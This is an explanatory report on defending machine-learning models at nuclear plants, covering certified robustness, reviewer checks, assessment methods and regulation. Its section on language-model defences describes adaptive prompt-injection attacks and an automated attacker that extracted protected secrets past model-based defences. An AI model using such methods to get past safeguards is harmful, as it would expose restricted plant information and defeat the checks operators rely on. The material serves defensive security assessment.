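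Using several different models can avoid the shared failures of identical copies. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) replaces a single detector with a pool of neural networks. It also makes small changes to the electrical properties of transmission lines, so that an attacker's knowledge of the grid becomes outdated. The combination detected forged data with over 99 percent accuracy. An operator could not vary a reactor's cooling system as freely, because each variation would need its own safety review.

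The benefit of using diverse models depends on how different they are. Attacks seldom carried over between the heat exchanger networks described earlier, but often carried over between language models from different companies. Models with different architectures can also learn the same mistake from one poisoned archive. When two models disagree, someone still has to find out which is right, preferably by taking another measurement.

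### A guarantee with a radius

Engineers who test a defence learn only that the attacks they tried did not work. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no change to the input below a certain size can alter the model's output. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) shows how to get such a guarantee for almost any classifier, however large.

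In randomised smoothing, a program makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each and returns the classifier's most common answer. A small change to the input moves the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly. The old and new clouds still overlap, so a clear majority can't turn into a minority until the change reaches a certain size. Cohen and colleagues proved that the answer stays the same for every change shorter than

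*R* = (*σ*/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂))

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise, *p*₁ is the probability of the most common answer and *p*₂ that of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share *p* of the curve to its left. With *σ* = 0.25, *p*₁ = 0.99 and *p*₂ = 0.01,

*R* = 0.125 × (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 0.58

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each reading. A radius of 0.58 therefore covers a shift of up to 0.58 standard deviations in one reading, 0.058 in each of 100 readings, or 0.0058 in each of 10,000. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) likewise reports small radii when an attacker may change every input a little, and attributes them to theoretical limits.

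The plant has only the readings it receives, which someone may already have altered. The guarantee still helps because it also works from the received readings back to the true ones. If the radius around the received readings is 0.58 and the true readings lie within it, the true readings would have produced the same answer.

The toy alarm with 100 readings shows that a certificate can measure a weakness without removing it. With noise of 0.25, 94.5 percent of the noisy copies trigger the alarm, which gives a certified radius of 0.40. The earlier attack, which shifted all 100 readings by 0.05, has a length of 0.5, so it falls outside this radius, and it still succeeds. Cohen and colleagues proved that smoothing does not change the classifications of a linear model such as this one. It can make a neural network more robust, usually with some loss of accuracy.

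In tests on ImageNet, a smoothed classifier labeled 67 percent of the photographs correctly, and 49 percent correctly with a guaranteed radius of at least 0.5. Stronger noise gave a guaranteed radius of 1.0 for 37 percent but reduced ordinary accuracy to 57 percent. Calculating each certificate took 100,000 noisy copies and 110 seconds on a graphics processor of the time, while an answer without a certificate took 100 copies and 0.15 seconds.

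A certificate guarantees only that the answer is stable, not that it is correct. A poisoned model can rate a worn pump as healthy throughout the radius and still receive an excellent certificate. The guarantee doesn't cover forged readings outside the radius or a sentence hidden in a manual. Each certificate also has a small chance of being wrong, at most 0.1 percent in these experiments. An attacker may be able to make the vote so close that the program declines to answer.

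Researchers have since eased some of these limitations. *RRISE* (2026) replaces thousands of noisy runs with one run of a second model that estimates the radius. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends a different method, whose guarantees don't depend on chance, to models with billions of parameters. The paper describes even a 0.1 percent error rate as too high where a guarantee must be absolute.

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) brings smoothing closer to plant security by applying it to a network intrusion detector. The detector resisted fixed attacks up to 30 percentage points more often than its certificates guaranteed. The two rates cover different samples and types of change, so the gap only roughly indicates how conservative the certificates are.

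### Defences for language models in 2025 and 2026

No comparable guarantee protects a document assistant against prompt injection, so evidence about its defences comes from testing them with attacks. Tests that use a fixed list of attacks tend to overstate how well the defences work. Nasr and colleagues showed this in 2025, and later work found the same pattern.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful fixed attack on each of several defences with the most successful adaptive attack, in which the attacker could revise the text after each attempt. On one small model, the average success rate was 21.7 percent for fixed attacks and 41.8 percent for adaptive ones. The researchers ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 cases known to be vulnerable, so the choice of cases may explain part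 of the difference.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tried to make a model reveal secrets protected by nine different sets of defences, learning from its failures over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that worked was ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user saw it, and it let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. The researchers had inserted the secrets themselves, so the code was presumably written to look for them. A plant could use such a filter for passwords or document numbers, but the filter could not catch all wrong maintenance advice, because the plant has no list of everything a model might get wrong.

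*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues for combining several unrelated signals, such as where a text came from and whether different models disagree about it, so that an attacker would have to evade all of them at once. This is plausible, but the signals have to be truly unrelated, and each one adds false alarms. Plants that install an assistant now should expect some attacks to succeed and should limit what those attacks can do.

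### Limiting what a wrong answer can do

Case Lackner and Zarka recommend that highly digital nuclear facilities put reliability and resilience ahead of "the unrealistic goal of preventing every attack". They use "reliability" to mean removing any opportunity for digital systems to affect fundamental safety functions, and "resilience" to mean the ability to return quickly to safe, stable operation after an incident. Passive safety systems support reliability in this sense because they work without a command from a computer. In many reactors, for example, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. If the current stops, the rods fall in and end the chain reaction.

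Their argument is convincing for sabotage, because a wrong answer does limited harm if it can't affect anything important. It is weaker for secrets, because a recovery plan can't make a guard roster secret again after a model has disclosed it. Case Lackner and Zarka do not propose giving up prevention, and they keep the graded approach and layers of defence.

In practice, reliability means keeping the model advisory, so its output has no effect until a person acts on it. CISA advises operators to limit direct AI control that doesn't involve a person, and says large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for OT. Case Lackner and Zarka cite a 2024 framework from the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators that weighs the consequences of an AI failure against the system's autonomy. A model that only offers insight on minor matters is relatively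 easy to accept, while using a highly autonomous one in an important safety function is inadvisable.

An advisory model can gradually gain control. If a plant adds a script that turns every estimate above 80 percent from the pump model into a work order, the model's output directs maintenance even though nobody has changed the model. The plant should review such a script as carefully as a new control system.

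Protection functions belong in simple equipment that does not depend on the model. For instance, a switch might stop a pump when its bearing reaches 95 degrees. To be independent, the switch must have its own thermometer, no data connection to the model, and a limit that the model can't change. The switch can't predict wear weeks ahead, as the pump model can, and it may sometimes stop a healthy pump. But engineers can test it at 94 and 96 degrees and know what it will do.

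### How much a human reviewer can catch

Many of these designs depend on a person to notice a bad recommendation. As discussed earlier, haste and repetition can weaken such checks, and CISA acknowledges the problem. Operators who rely on AI may miss problems the model fails to detect and lose the skill to run equipment by hand, while frequent false alarms distract them. When AI influences control directly, a problem can also escalate before anyone notices it.

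The objection settles the matter for decisions that must be made in seconds. A person who has five seconds to approve an action can do little more than trust the model, so simple automatic equipment should make such decisions. A maintenance planner usually has days, so the main danger is approving the model's recommendations out of habit.

A plant can measure how habit affects a planner's review of AI recommendations. Airports test luggage screeners in a similar way, by showing them fake images of weapons. A plant could add 20 false recommendations to a month's work and intercept any the planner approves. If the planner catches 12, the review stops about 60 percent of such errors, and designers should use that figure instead of assuming the review stops nearly all of them.

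Reviewers also do better with evidence that does not come from the model. CISA recommends training staff to check AI output against other sensors or their own senses. A technician with a hand-held vibration meter gets a reading that an attacker on the plant's network hasn't altered. Checking every pump this way would cancel much of the model's benefit, but checking a random 5 percent is practical. If an attacker has to falsify 20 ratings, the chance that at least one is checked is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent.

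### A fallback that works

CISA advises operators to set thresholds at which a system returns to conventional automation or manual control, and to include AI system failures in their incident plans. For the pump model, the fallback could be the fixed inspection schedule the plant used before. For the anomaly detector, it could be ordinary alarms and more frequent operator rounds. For the document assistant, it could be the original manuals.

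An attacker may want to trigger the fallback, for instance by sending readings so odd that engineers switch off the detector before the real attack begins. The fallback therefore has to be safe for weeks, with enough trained people and spare parts to keep it going. Staff need to practise it while the model is still working, because an inspection schedule unused for five years may list pumps the plant has since replaced.

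The plan also has to cover systems far from the reactor. Alkis (2026) points out in *Building Nuclear Cyber Resilience in the Asia-Pacific* that a cyberattack can block access to security records, disable entry systems or delay an emergency response without directly affecting the reactor. If a plant uses a face recognition model at its gate, the guards need a current paper list of employees and enough people to check it at the morning shift change.

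## What must an assessor understand about a model to judge its security?

Before a plant relies on a model, an assessor has to judge whether the model is secure enough. The assessor may be a regulator's inspector or an engineer on the plant's security team. For ordinary software, the assessor can follow an established method for showing that a program does what it should and nothing else. Much of that method doesn't work on a model's learned behaviour.

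### How engineers verify ordinary plant software

Suppose a small program stops a pump when its bearing gets too hot. Engineers begin with a written requirement, such as "stop the pump within one second when the bearing reaches 95 degrees". They turn it into a design and then into code, and keep a table that links each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They can use this table for safety, to find missing functions, and for security, because code that matches no requirement may be a harmless leftover or something an attacker added.

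Colleagues who did not write the code then review it line by line. Testers run each piece separately, for instance at 94.9 and 95.0 degrees and with the thermometer disconnected, then test the whole program on the real equipment. CNSC, ONR and NRC's *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators, lists separate standards for writing requirements, reviewing code, testing its units, documenting the tests and controlling later changes.

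The code review makes the tests far more informative. An engineer who has read the line that sets the limit at 95 degrees knows that the program treats 96, 97 and 150 degrees alike, so two tests, one on each side of the limit, cover practically every temperature.

### Where the method stops working for a model

The first difficulty is that nobody specifies which readings should produce which answer. Engineers can require the model to catch 95 percent of the failures in a set of test records, but that doesn't specify which 5 percent it may miss.

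Reviewers can still read the code that runs the model and the code that trains it, and link both to requirements, but they can't do this for the parameters. The 0.6 in the two-input pump model came from the maintenance records, and no requirement specifies why it should be 0.6 rather than 0.58. Reviewers also can't look for parameters without a purpose, as they would look for code without a requirement, because nobody assigned a purpose to any parameter.

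Real models make this much harder. *Investigation of Machine Learning Approaches for Condition Monitoring of Boiling Water Reactor Recirculation Pumps* (Villarreal, Matrachisia and colleagues, 2025) describes two neural networks that NRC staff built to learn about such tools. One detects abnormal behaviour in a reactor's two recirculation pumps, and the other identifies the fault. The detector is small by current standards and takes only seven inputs, but it has 251,783 parameters.

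Testing a neural network's units separately doesn't work, because nobody specified what each one should output. Testers of ordinary software often measure how much of the code their tests have run. In a typical neural network, almost every input goes through the same multiplications, so a single test can run all the code but reveal very little about what the model has learned.

Engineers can still test the whole model on examples, but because they can't read its logic, they have no good reason to assume that a correct answer on one input means correct answers on similar inputs. CNSC, ONR and NRC consider that testing alone cannot give significant assurance of most AI systems' safety. They also write that nobody yet has a way to calculate how likely an AI component is to fail. Counting a model's errors in a test does support a limit on its failure rate, but only under conditions that an attacker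 can easily break.

### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a model fails on a share *p* of its inputs. The chance that it passes *n* independent tests without a failure is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*pn*)

For 95 percent confidence, the assessor looks for the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring. Setting e^(−*pn*) equal to 0.05 gives *pn* ≈ 3, so *n* tests without a failure support the claim that

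*p* < 3/*n*

Showing a failure rate below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. If one test fails, the total rises to about 47,000. If a model makes one prediction a month for each of a plant's 100 pumps, it produces 1,200 results a year, so 30,000 results would take 25 years. The plant's engineers would retrain the model many times before then, and results from the old versions would not automatically apply to the new ones.

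There is even less evidence about how often the model misses failures. If the plant keeps 20 records of failed pumps out of training and the model recognises all 20, the result supports only the claim that the model misses fewer than about 15 percent of failures.

Villarreal and colleagues tested their two networks together on 27 simulated faults, and the networks detected and correctly named all of them, within 7.4 seconds on average. By the same formula, this supports a failure rate below about 11 percent, and even that is optimistic because the researchers chose the faults instead of drawing them at random. Many readings don't guarantee many independent tests, either. The detector's training data contained 14,878 readings, but they were one second apart in a single run of about four hours.

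This arithmetic also applies to ordinary software, but engineers can add test results to what they know from reading the code. Most of the evidence about a large model comes from tests.

The limit of 3/*n* holds only if the inputs the model receives in use come from the same source as the test inputs. Suppose a model fails on one input in a million. It has a 97 percent chance of passing 30,000 random tests. If it passes, the assessor would correctly conclude that it fails on fewer than one ordinary input in 10,000. But an attacker who finds one of the failing inputs can make the model fail every time by reusing it. Without other evidence, the assessor should assume that an attack on the model will succeed and examine the consequences.

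### The questions to ask

*What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025) describes a trial review of this kind by three American organisations. Argonne National Laboratory supplied a mock application for an AI system that monitors sodium purification at METL, the test loop described earlier. Sandia National Laboratories supplied the framework for judging it, and NRC staff took part. The framework covers performance, robustness, transparency, security and usability, each on four levels. For transparency, the lowest level is "black box" and the highest is an "accurate mental model", meaning that users correctly understand how the system behaves.

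The reviewers asked how the developers had divided their data for training and testing, how they had set the alarm threshold, and how removing a faulty sensor changed the results. The reviewers did not mention an attacker in any of the published questions, although the framework includes data poisoning and tampering. A security assessor needs to ask similar questions with an attacker in mind.

An assessor has to examine a model's training data as carefully as a written requirement, because the data partly replace that requirement. The NRC staff's fault classifier learned from 500 simulated runs of each of six faults, and in every run the fault began abruptly after five seconds. An assessor who understands training would suspect that the network had learned to recognise the sudden jump as much as the fault itself. Villarreal and colleagues say they are uncertain how it would respond to slower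 faults. An attacker might therefore try changing the readings gradually.

**Where does its valid range end?** The range depends on which combinations of readings the model learned from, not just the highest and lowest value of each. Suppose the pump records include vibrations from 1 to 6 and bearings up to 8 degrees warm, but the hot bearings all belonged to pumps that vibrated strongly. A vibration of 1 with a bearing 8 degrees warm is within both limits, yet the model has never learned from anything like it. An attacker who forges one reading and leaves the others alone can easily produce such a combination. The range also depends on operating conditions. The NRC staff trained their detector only at full power and did not test it at reduced power, although reactors normally lose power gradually before refuelling.

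**Which inputs is it most sensitive to?** An assessor needs to know how much each input affects the estimate and how far an attacker could change it without attracting attention. The two-input pump model gives the worn pump an 82 percent chance of failure. Lowering the vibration reading by 1 reduces that to 71 percent, while lowering the bearing temperature by 1 degree reduces it to 77. But suppose bearing temperatures often vary by 4 degrees for harmless reasons, while vibration seldom varies by as much as 1. An attacker could then lower the bearing reading by 4 degrees without attracting attention, which would reduce the estimate to 57 percent. In that case the bearing sensor is more important to protect, even though vibration has the larger weight. In a neural network, the sensitivities also change with the readings, so engineers have to measure them in many different conditions.

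**What does it do outside its range?** If the worn pump's thermometer fails and shows the bearing 40 degrees colder than usual, the score drops to −12.3 and the estimated chance of failure to about one in 220,000. The formula has no output for "unknown". The NRC staff's classifier has the same limitation, because its six probabilities always add up to 100 percent. It picks one of the six faults even when nothing is wrong, so the staff used it only after the detector had raised an alarm. They then tried a seventh fault, a leaking heat exchanger tube, and the detector could not distinguish it from normal operation, a failure that tests on the original six faults could not have revealed. Apparently, none of the seven readings showed the leak clearly enough.

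**Who can retrain it or change its settings?** The staff doubled their first alarm threshold because ordinary fluctuations triggered it. The correction was sensible, but it shows that someone can make a detector much less sensitive by changing one number outside the network, while a signature on the parameter file remains valid. Retraining can also have side effects. When the staff trained a new classifier to recognise the leak as well, its overall performance dropped and it learned the original six faults differently.

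**What acts on its output?** CNSC, ONR and NRC give the example of a model that recommends less maintenance on a plant's turbine. The turbine has no safety function, but with less maintenance it may shut down unexpectedly more often. Each shutdown can trip the reactor, which puts extra demands on its protection systems. An assessor who looked only at the model's output, a list of maintenance jobs, would miss this. The regulators also distinguish between serious uses where a person has time to check the output and those where nobody does. In the second case, either the model has to work properly or a more robust system has to make up for its failure.

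For the plant's own pump model, the assessor could ask for the following evidence.

| Question | Evidence to request |
|---|---|
| Training data | The source of each record, who labelled it as a failure, and a log of later edits |
| Valid range | Plots of the readings in combination, and the check that rejects unfamiliar ones |
| Sensitivity | Ratings recalculated after shifting each sensor by its normal variation |
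| Behaviour outside the range | Results with disconnected, frozen and missing sensors |
| Retraining and settings | A list of accounts that can change the archive, parameters or threshold, and the results of each retest |
| Use of the output | Every person and program that receives a rating, and what each does with it |

### What explanations can show

Explanation methods usually show only how much each input raised or lowered a particular output. For the pump model, this is easy to calculate. The worn pump, with a vibration of 5 and a bearing 6 degrees warm, scores 3.3 higher than the healthy pump, with a vibration of 2 and a bearing 1 degree warm. Vibration accounts for 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 of the difference and the bearing for 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. The planner can use these numbers to decide what staff should look at when they open the pump.

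When inputs interact, different methods of explaining a model's output can give different results. Suppose an alarm sounds only if pressure and temperature are both high. Lowering either one silences it, so a method that changes one input at a time gives each full credit. Another method, based on Shapley values from game theory, averages each input's effect over every order in which the two could have risen, and gives each half the credit. Both results are correct, but they measure slightly different things, so the assessor needs to know which method the developer used.

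An explanation is also based on the readings the model receives, even if they are false. If an attacker lowers the worn pump's vibration reading from 5 to 2, the estimate falls to 43 percent, and the explanation correctly shows that vibration added nothing. Explanations can still help defenders. The Purdue detector that identified replayed signals used one to identify which signals had triggered the alarm. But each explanation covers a single output, so sensible explanations for many outputs don't rule out a bad output for another input.

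Interpretability research tries to work out what the parts inside a neural network calculate. Researchers have worked out in detail how some small networks do simple tasks, and they can find features in large language models that represent particular ideas. In 2024, Anthropic researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of the company's models, and the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations, which showed that such features can influence what a model does. A feature that responds to a strange trigger is good evidence of a backdoor, but a search that finds no such feature does not rule one out, because nobody can yet account for everything a large model does.

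CNSC, ONR and NRC wrote in a 2024 paper that it was not feasible to see how an AI system's output relates to its inputs. This is still largely true of large networks, but not of a model with three parameters. The same paper advises designers to use the simplest possible technology, so an assessor can fairly ask why a simpler model would not be enough. Villarreal and colleagues chose the size of their networks arbitrarily, as a starting point, so their results don't show that monitoring two pumps requires a quarter of a million parameters.

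### Can the assessor leave the model closed?

Some engineers would say that an assessor doesn't need to understand the model at all if other equipment limits what it can do. CNSC, ONR and NRC suggest that conventional systems could restrict an AI component's inputs and outputs, so that people trust the overall design rather than the component.

Suppose a model chooses a pump's speed to save energy, and a conventional controller accepts only speeds between 70 and 90 percent. If engineers can show that every speed in that range is safe, they don't need to know why the model chose a particular one. Even if they assume the model is always wrong, the remaining risk is that the controller fails to enforce the limits. They can verify the controller with the usual requirements, reviews and tests.

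This argument is strong where a safe range exists, but finding one can be difficult. A speed of 70 percent may be safe when two pumps are running and too low when one has stopped. A series of permitted speeds can also do damage, for example if the model swings the pump between 70 and 90 percent all day. Limits on speed also don't protect any secrets in the training data.

The argument is weaker for models that monitor equipment, because their most harmful output is often "healthy", which they must be able to output. The plant can limit the consequences by opening every pump for inspection at least once every two years, regardless of the model's output. The model could then bring an inspection forward but not delay it beyond two years, so the plant would lose some of the savings it wanted from the model.

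The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency held workshops where regulators, operators and technology developers examined a hypothetical anomaly detector. According to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026), the participants concluded that explainability alone is not enough for uses with serious safety consequences. They suggested checking the model's output against fixed rules or physics models, and setting tight boundaries so that nobody uses the model outside the conditions it was trained for. Engineers can't set those boundaries without knowing the training conditions. These checks and boundaries reduce how much an assessor has to know about the model's internal workings, but the assessor still needs to understand its data, its range and how its output is used.

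### What regulators have done so far

The principles paper that the three regulators published in September 2024 advises operators to start from existing nuclear standards, find out where these do not fit an AI system, and cover the gaps in other ways. The paper is neither a requirement nor formal guidance. It describes the security challenges of AI as at least as significant as those of existing software, but it does not cover hackers' use of AI. The regulators thought agreed standards for AI in nuclear plants were unlikely to be available soon.

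The NRC is now working with French and German organisations to turn such principles into practice. That project is about using language software in regulators' own work, such as sorting reports of plant events, and not about the security of models at plants. (The agency's newest pages say "super intelligence" instead of AI. NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that this follows an executive order of 29 September and that the technologies are the same.)

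In October 2024, the NRC published the Southwest Research Institute's assessment of NRC rules. The institute examined the regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, and found potential gaps in 71 of the guides. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the largest group concerns periodic testing and monitoring, where the guides imply that a person does the work. The institute found the guides on safety software adequate for AI but said they might need additions. It wanted systems to detect inputs very different from their training data, recognise anomalous outputs and stop errors from spreading.

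NRC staff took the assessment as mostly good news. Matt Dennis, a senior data scientist at the agency, said in February 2025 that the regulations are "fairly flexible enough to adapt to artificial intelligence", according to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI*. He added that verifying that a model is explainable and interpretable is more nuanced. In November 2026 the NRC still described the framework as "generally sufficient", but said more guidance might help in some areas.

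The agency has also worked on how closely to examine different models. Iyengar (2026), in *Public Meeting on Digital Condition Monitoring and Maintenance and Diagnostic (M&D) Centers*, describes a graded approach to monitoring tools, in which scrutiny depends on how important the equipment is, what the tool does (describe, diagnose or predict), what its failure would cause, and how well proven the technology is. For machine learning, NRC staff are developing a way to evaluate autonomy, reliability and explainability, a list that does not include security. NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* reports that staff and laboratory researchers presented a draft report on the mock review in March 2026.

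The NRC took up security more directly in May 2026, when it invited small businesses to bid for a research contract worth up to $250,000. Washington Technology's *NRC seeks research foundation for AI regulation in nuclear plants* reports that the contractor will list how plants use or plan to use AI, compare the risks with the controls in Regulatory Guide 5.71 to find gaps, and draft a framework for assessing AI systems. The solicitation separates ordinary software risks from AI-specific ones such as model tampering and data poisoning, according to OrangeSlices AI's *NRC Targets AI and Nuclear Cybersecurity in New Small Business Solicitation*. Bidding closed on 2 June, according to the listing for NRC's *Cybersecurity of Novel Technology Implementations* (2026), and the agency does not appear to have announced a winner. Three weeks after the deadline, it proposed cutting about a fifth of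 the controls in Regulatory Guide 5.71, so the list the contractor has to work from may soon change.

The IAEA approved a research project on the computer security of AI in nuclear facilities on 30 April 2025. Its *Enhancing Computer Security of Artificial Intelligence Applications for Nuclear Technologies* sets out plans to identify vulnerabilities and protective measures and to develop assessment tools and training. The agency wants facilities and countries to become "informed consumers" of AI. In August 2025 it was still collecting or evaluating proposals, and it does not seem to have published results since.

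The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP) organised a panel on regulating AI and computer security at the IAEA's computer security conference, held from 11 to 15 May 2026. According to the VCDNP, the panellists saw verifying "black box" models as a major challenge for regulators. They wanted designers to build in security from the start, and stressed the value of IAEA research projects like the one approved in 2025.

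### Does AI need new nuclear rules?

Few of those involved are asking for a new regulation. *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) reports that an NRC working group compared nine options. The four it liked least were writing new rules, leaving everything unchanged, relying on general AI standards, and revising the existing guides one by one. The group recommended a phased approach in which each technical area chooses the type of guidance that suits it, beginning with topics such as online monitoring or AI for cybersecurity.

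At an NRC workshop in 2024, the Nuclear Energy Institute called for a flexible framework, and companies asked for "sandboxes" where they and the regulator could try out safety-related uses together, according to Lamb's *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence*. Case Lackner and Zarka worry more about delay, arguing that the security challenges are evolving faster than national and international advice. They want practical guidance that experts keep up to date.

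A wider dispute about prescriptive security rules also affects AI, because less prescriptive rules leave more to assessors' judgement. The NRC describes its June 2026 proposal as replacing decades-old prescriptive security requirements with a performance-based framework, which sets the results plants must achieve and gives them more choice about how to achieve them. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) objects, on grounds unrelated to AI, that the proposal would let owners dramatically weaken their protection against terrorist attacks.

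The staff are probably right that the existing law is broad enough. 10 CFR 73.54 requires a plant to protect its important computer systems against attack, and this requirement doesn't exclude models. The harder problem is showing that a plant has met it. Dennis acknowledges that without guidance, both the applicant and the evaluator struggle to tell whether an application is complete. A new regulation would not solve this by itself, because regulators would still need an agreed way to measure how well a model resists attack. Guidance on what evidence to request could help sooner, even if it only stopped assessors from accepting a high score on ordinary test data as proof of security.

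## How exposed are nuclear facilities today?

How urgently assessors need such guidance depends on how much plants already rely on AI models and whether anyone is likely to attack them. There is little public evidence on either question. In mid-2026 the NRC was still looking for a contractor to list the uses of AI at American plants, so most of what outsiders know comes from company announcements and research reports.

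### What is in use and what is still planned

Case Lackner and Zarka reported in April 2025 that nuclear facilities were already using AI in some applications and considering others. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told NDTV in June 2026 that nuclear plants "have a lot already of AI" in design, safety and operations. He gave no figures, and "AI" covers anything from a language model to a statistical program installed 20 years ago.

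Nuclear plants have used generative AI mainly for paperwork. In November 2024, Pacific Gas and Electric announced that it was installing Neutron Enterprise, a system from the start-up Atomic Canyon, at its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. The system runs on hardware at the site and helps staff search the plant's records, much as the document assistant does. The utility has described it as a search tool and said that people will still make the decisions.

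In September 2024, the reactor supplier Westinghouse launched Hive, a generative AI system built on the company's own engineering records. In 2025, Westinghouse began working with Google Cloud to use Hive to plan the construction of new reactors. An error in a supplier's system could spread through drawings and procedures to many plants, including plants that don't use AI themselves.

Plant owners have long used pattern-recognition software to watch pumps and turbines from central offices. Models that predict failures are newer, and some are still at the research stage. Idaho National Laboratory, for example, developed some using records from the large water pumps at the Salem plant in New Jersey. Software already helps analysts read signals from probes that pass through steam generator tubes, while neural networks that look for cracks in ultrasonic scans are mostly still being tested. The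 IAEA has also introduced AI into its checks on nuclear sites, and its director general, Rafael Grossi, said its experts review the results.

In 2020 Eggers and Sample listed face recognition and the detection of unusual behaviour as current uses of AI in physical protection. They expected voice recognition to follow, along with systems that combine cameras with radar or infrared sensors. They also noted that firewalls, antivirus programs and intrusion detectors typically contain machine learning. A plant can therefore acquire a machine-learning model by renewing its antivirus licence, without anyone deciding to adopt AI.

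Digital twins of the kind described earlier are largely at the research stage, and autonomous control is further off. Eggers and Sample expected advanced reactors and microreactors to use AI-based control with little human involvement. NDTV describes small reactors as more automated than older ones and says some can be operated remotely. However, automation doesn't require machine learning, since a controller with fixed rules can also run a reactor. No commercial power reactor is publicly known to have a learned model in direct control.

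### Which uses matter most

The table ranks these uses for a typical power plant, from most to least serious. It covers only sabotage and accidents. The order is a judgement and depends on how each plant uses the model's output.

| Use | Status | What a wrong answer could lead to | What would still stand in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous reactor control | Proposed | The reactor moves towards an unsafe state | Separate protection system, passive safety features |
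| Cameras, face recognition and intrusion alarms | In use, with more advanced types planned | An intruder enters unnoticed | Other sensors, guards, locked doors |
| Network monitoring | In use | Hackers stay in the network unnoticed | Network separation, access controls, protection system |
| Digital twins | Research and trials | Operators act on a false picture | Plant instruments, operators' judgement, protection system |
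| Inspection analysis | Partly in use, newer methods on trial | A crack goes unrepaired | Human analyst, next inspection, leak detection, emergency cooling |
| Equipment monitoring | In use | A worn pump stays in service | Fixed alarms, routine inspection, standby pump, protection system |
| Document search and paperwork | In use | A technician follows a wrong instruction | Reviewer, technician, test after the work, fixed alarms, protection system |

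The newest tools in everyday use, such as Diablo Canyon's, mostly pose relatively little risk. Security tools are the exception, because plants already use them and an error can let an intruder in. Some proposals would go much further. Eggers and Sample mention autonomous weapons for perimeter defence, which could injure the plant's own staff if someone attacked the model.

If the table ranked systems by the risk to secrets, document search would come first, because it has access to the most restricted text and no later barrier can undo a disclosure.

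Counting barriers can also make a facility look safer than it is. Suppose each of the four barriers behind the pump model fails one time in ten. If they fail independently, all four fail together one time in 10,000. But the model probably rates the standby pump too, and the planner may use its ratings to postpone routine inspections. Someone who falsifies the ratings then removes two of the barriers, and the other two fail together one time in 100.

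### The incident record

There is no publicly known case of an attack on a machine-learning model at a nuclear facility, whether by evasion, data poisoning, prompt injection or model theft. Ordinary intrusions do happen. Fuming Jiang, who directs the IAEA's office of safety and security coordination, told NDTV that "there has been hacking of nuclear power plants". NDTV describes two cases, Kudankulam and Stuxnet, and neither involved a machine-learning model.

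The lack of known cases is weak evidence that there have been none. An attack on a model can look like an ordinary error, and conventional logs may show nothing unusual. Operators also have reasons to keep quiet. If five such attacks had taken place worldwide and each had a 20 percent chance of becoming public, the chance that outsiders would have heard of none would be 0.8⁵, or 33 percent. With 20 attacks, it would be about 1 percent, so the lack of known cases does suggest that such attacks are not common.

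*AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026) cites a Telegraph report that hackers backed by Iran broke into a British power plant in the summer of 2026 and caused a four-day shutdown. The case is hard to classify because the type of plant and the devices involved remain unknown. The Telegraph also reported that the attack had no effect on the wider power supply, which would fit a small plant better than a nuclear one. Nothing in the account suggests that the hackers attacked an AI model.

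### The Idaho judgement, six years later

In December 2020 Eggers and Sample wrote that attacks on AI systems were already possible, but that their likelihood was "much less than other, simpler cyber or physical attacks". This was expert judgement, as they had found no study that ranked the risk. Their view is plausible because a saboteur who wants to stop a pump can cut a cable or steal a password, and both take less knowledge than working out which false readings will mislead a model.

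They also expected AI-based attacks to become more probable and more frequent over the following 3 to 10 years, which means from the end of 2023 to the end of 2030. They expected this because operators would deploy more AI and attackers would become more skilled.

Both conditions now hold. Their list of nuclear uses did not include a document assistant, which plants now buy as a commercial product. Whether the forecast has come true depends on what "AI-based" means. If it means attacks on models, no public nuclear case supports it yet, although attackers have fooled models elsewhere, such as a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages. If it means attacks that use AI, the forecast was right. The comparison with simpler attacks has held up in either sense, since the known intrusions still rely mainly on familiar methods.

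### AI in the attacker's hands

AI can help an attacker study a target before attacking it. Eggers and Sample describe a 2018 US government alert about Russian hackers who apparently downloaded a small photo from a company's public website. When enlarged, the photo showed the models and status of the company's control equipment. A person had to notice that photo, but AI can examine every photo that a utility and its contractors have ever published. Plants can search their own published photos the same way and remove any that reveal too much, though someone else may already have copies.

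AI also makes unfamiliar equipment faster to study. *Iran's hackers are building out an AI arsenal* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the industrial security company Claroty used AI to repeat six months of manual research on refrigeration controls in 28 minutes, for about $6. Claroty already knew the answers, which makes it easier to recognise when a model has found them, and understanding a device doesn't give anyone access to it. Still, nuclear plants have a lot of specialised equipment that few people understand, and its obscurity now offers much less protection.

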